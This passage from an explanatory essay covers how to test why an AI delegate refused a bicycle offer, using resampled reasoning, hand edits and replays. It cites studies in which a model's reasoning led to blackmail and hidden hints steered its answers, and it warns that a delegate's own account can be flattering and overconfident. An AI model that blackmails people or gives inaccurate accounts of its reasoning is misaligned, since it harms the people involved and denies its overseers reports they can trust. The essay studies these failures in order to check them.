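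For the bicycle delegate, the investigator would restore the log and the reasoning up to the budget sentence and draw 100 continuations. The delegate refuses $910 in 75 per cent of runs overall. If it refused in 95 per cent of the runs that mentioned the budget and 40 per cent of those that didn't, the sentence probably affected the decision. If it refused in 75 per cent of both groups, the sentence would seem to have had no effect. Even the first result would need caution, because the runs that didn't mention the budget may already have been heading towards acceptance for another reason.

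Even if the delegate's written sentence about the budget had no effect on its decision, the budget itself may still have had one. The delegate could read the $900 limit in its instructions and refuse because of it, whether or not it wrote that reason down. To test the budget itself, the investigator has to change the limit and replay the offer.

An agent's reasoning can also be influenced by something it never mentions. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a small DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They took reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it and pasted increasingly long portions into a prompt that had no hint. The model became more likely to give the professor's answer, usually in small steps spread over the whole text. A seller's high opening price could influence a delegate's reasoning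 in the same way, without any sentence about it in the log.

### Editing the reasoning by hand

Instead of resampling, an investigator could write her own replacement sentence, such as "my client could probably stretch a little", and see whether the delegate accepts. Macar and colleagues found that this kind of edit can understate how much a thought matters. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or alternatives into the blackmail reasoning. The sentences were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in a different run, and all three kinds mostly had effects close to zero.

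The researchers then had the model write many possible next sentences at the same point and kept those with the intended meaning. These had larger and more consistent effects than the handwritten sentences, and some eliminated blackmail. In the blackmail scenario, the model carried on as though nothing had changed after 24.5 per cent of the handwritten sentences, compared with 11.4 per cent of those it wrote itself.

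The investigator should therefore sample possible next sentences from the delegate at that point and choose one that treats the budget as flexible. If none of several hundred samples does, the investigator has learned that the delegate rarely has that thought in this negotiation. Replays with edited offers don't have this problem in the same way, because the delegate didn't write the seller's messages.

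This finding also affects how to read *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which tested individual steps in mathematical reasoning by slightly altering their numbers. Each step was scored by how much the alteration changed the model's confidence in its final answer, once with the earlier steps intact and once with those altered too. In a revised version covering newer models, more than 30 per cent of Kimi-K2.6's steps and nearly 60 per cent of Qwen3.6-35B's had almost no effect. Some of those steps may matter more than their scores suggest, because altered numbers are artificial edits. But removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy, which suggests that many of them weren't needed.

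### Asking first and replaying afterwards

The delegate's account is most useful for deciding what to test. Suppose the delegate tells the buyer that it refused $910 because of her $900 budget, that it would have accepted $895, and that the seller's refusal to allow a test ride had worried it. The investigator might never have thought of the test ride, but can now replay the $910 offer 20 times without the seller's message about it, 20 times with a higher budget, and then run 20 replays with an offer of $895.

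On the acceptance curve from the earlier replays, the delegate accepts $895 in about two-thirds of runs, so its second claim is roughly right but too confident. The investigator should keep testing causes the delegate didn't mention, such as the opening price. Flattering answers are the most likely to be wrong, so if the delegate claims it would never exceed the limit, she should still test it with offers of $910 and $930.

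Asking the delegate could replace the replays if its answers were about as accurate as a second set of replays. With a standard error of $2.50 for each midpoint, two independent measurements of the same delegate would normally fall within about $7 of each other. The delegate's stated price would therefore need to be within about $7 of the measured one. The delegate would also need to give the chance of acceptance at several prices, as the curve does.

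The test has to include cases where the answer isn't obvious from the instructions. With a $900 limit, a delegate that just repeated the limit would be only $3 away from its true midpoint of $903. With the pass-through assumed earlier, the midpoint is $838 for an $800 limit and $968 for a $1,000 limit, so repeating the limit would miss by $38 and $32. A delegate that got those two midpoints right would show knowledge of its own behaviour.

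As with unchanged replays, the investigator would need 59 successes in a row, each in a separate negotiation, to put the likely failure rate below 5 per cent. No published result comes close to that standard, although none of these experiments tested a negotiator. At 120 runs for each curve, the check would take 7,080 runs, and the firm would have to repeat it whenever it changed the model. A firm with thousands of negotiations a month might find that worthwhile, because it could then answer each user's question with a single query. For a single dispute over a bicycle, it takes far fewer runs to ask the delegate and use 60 runs to check its answer.
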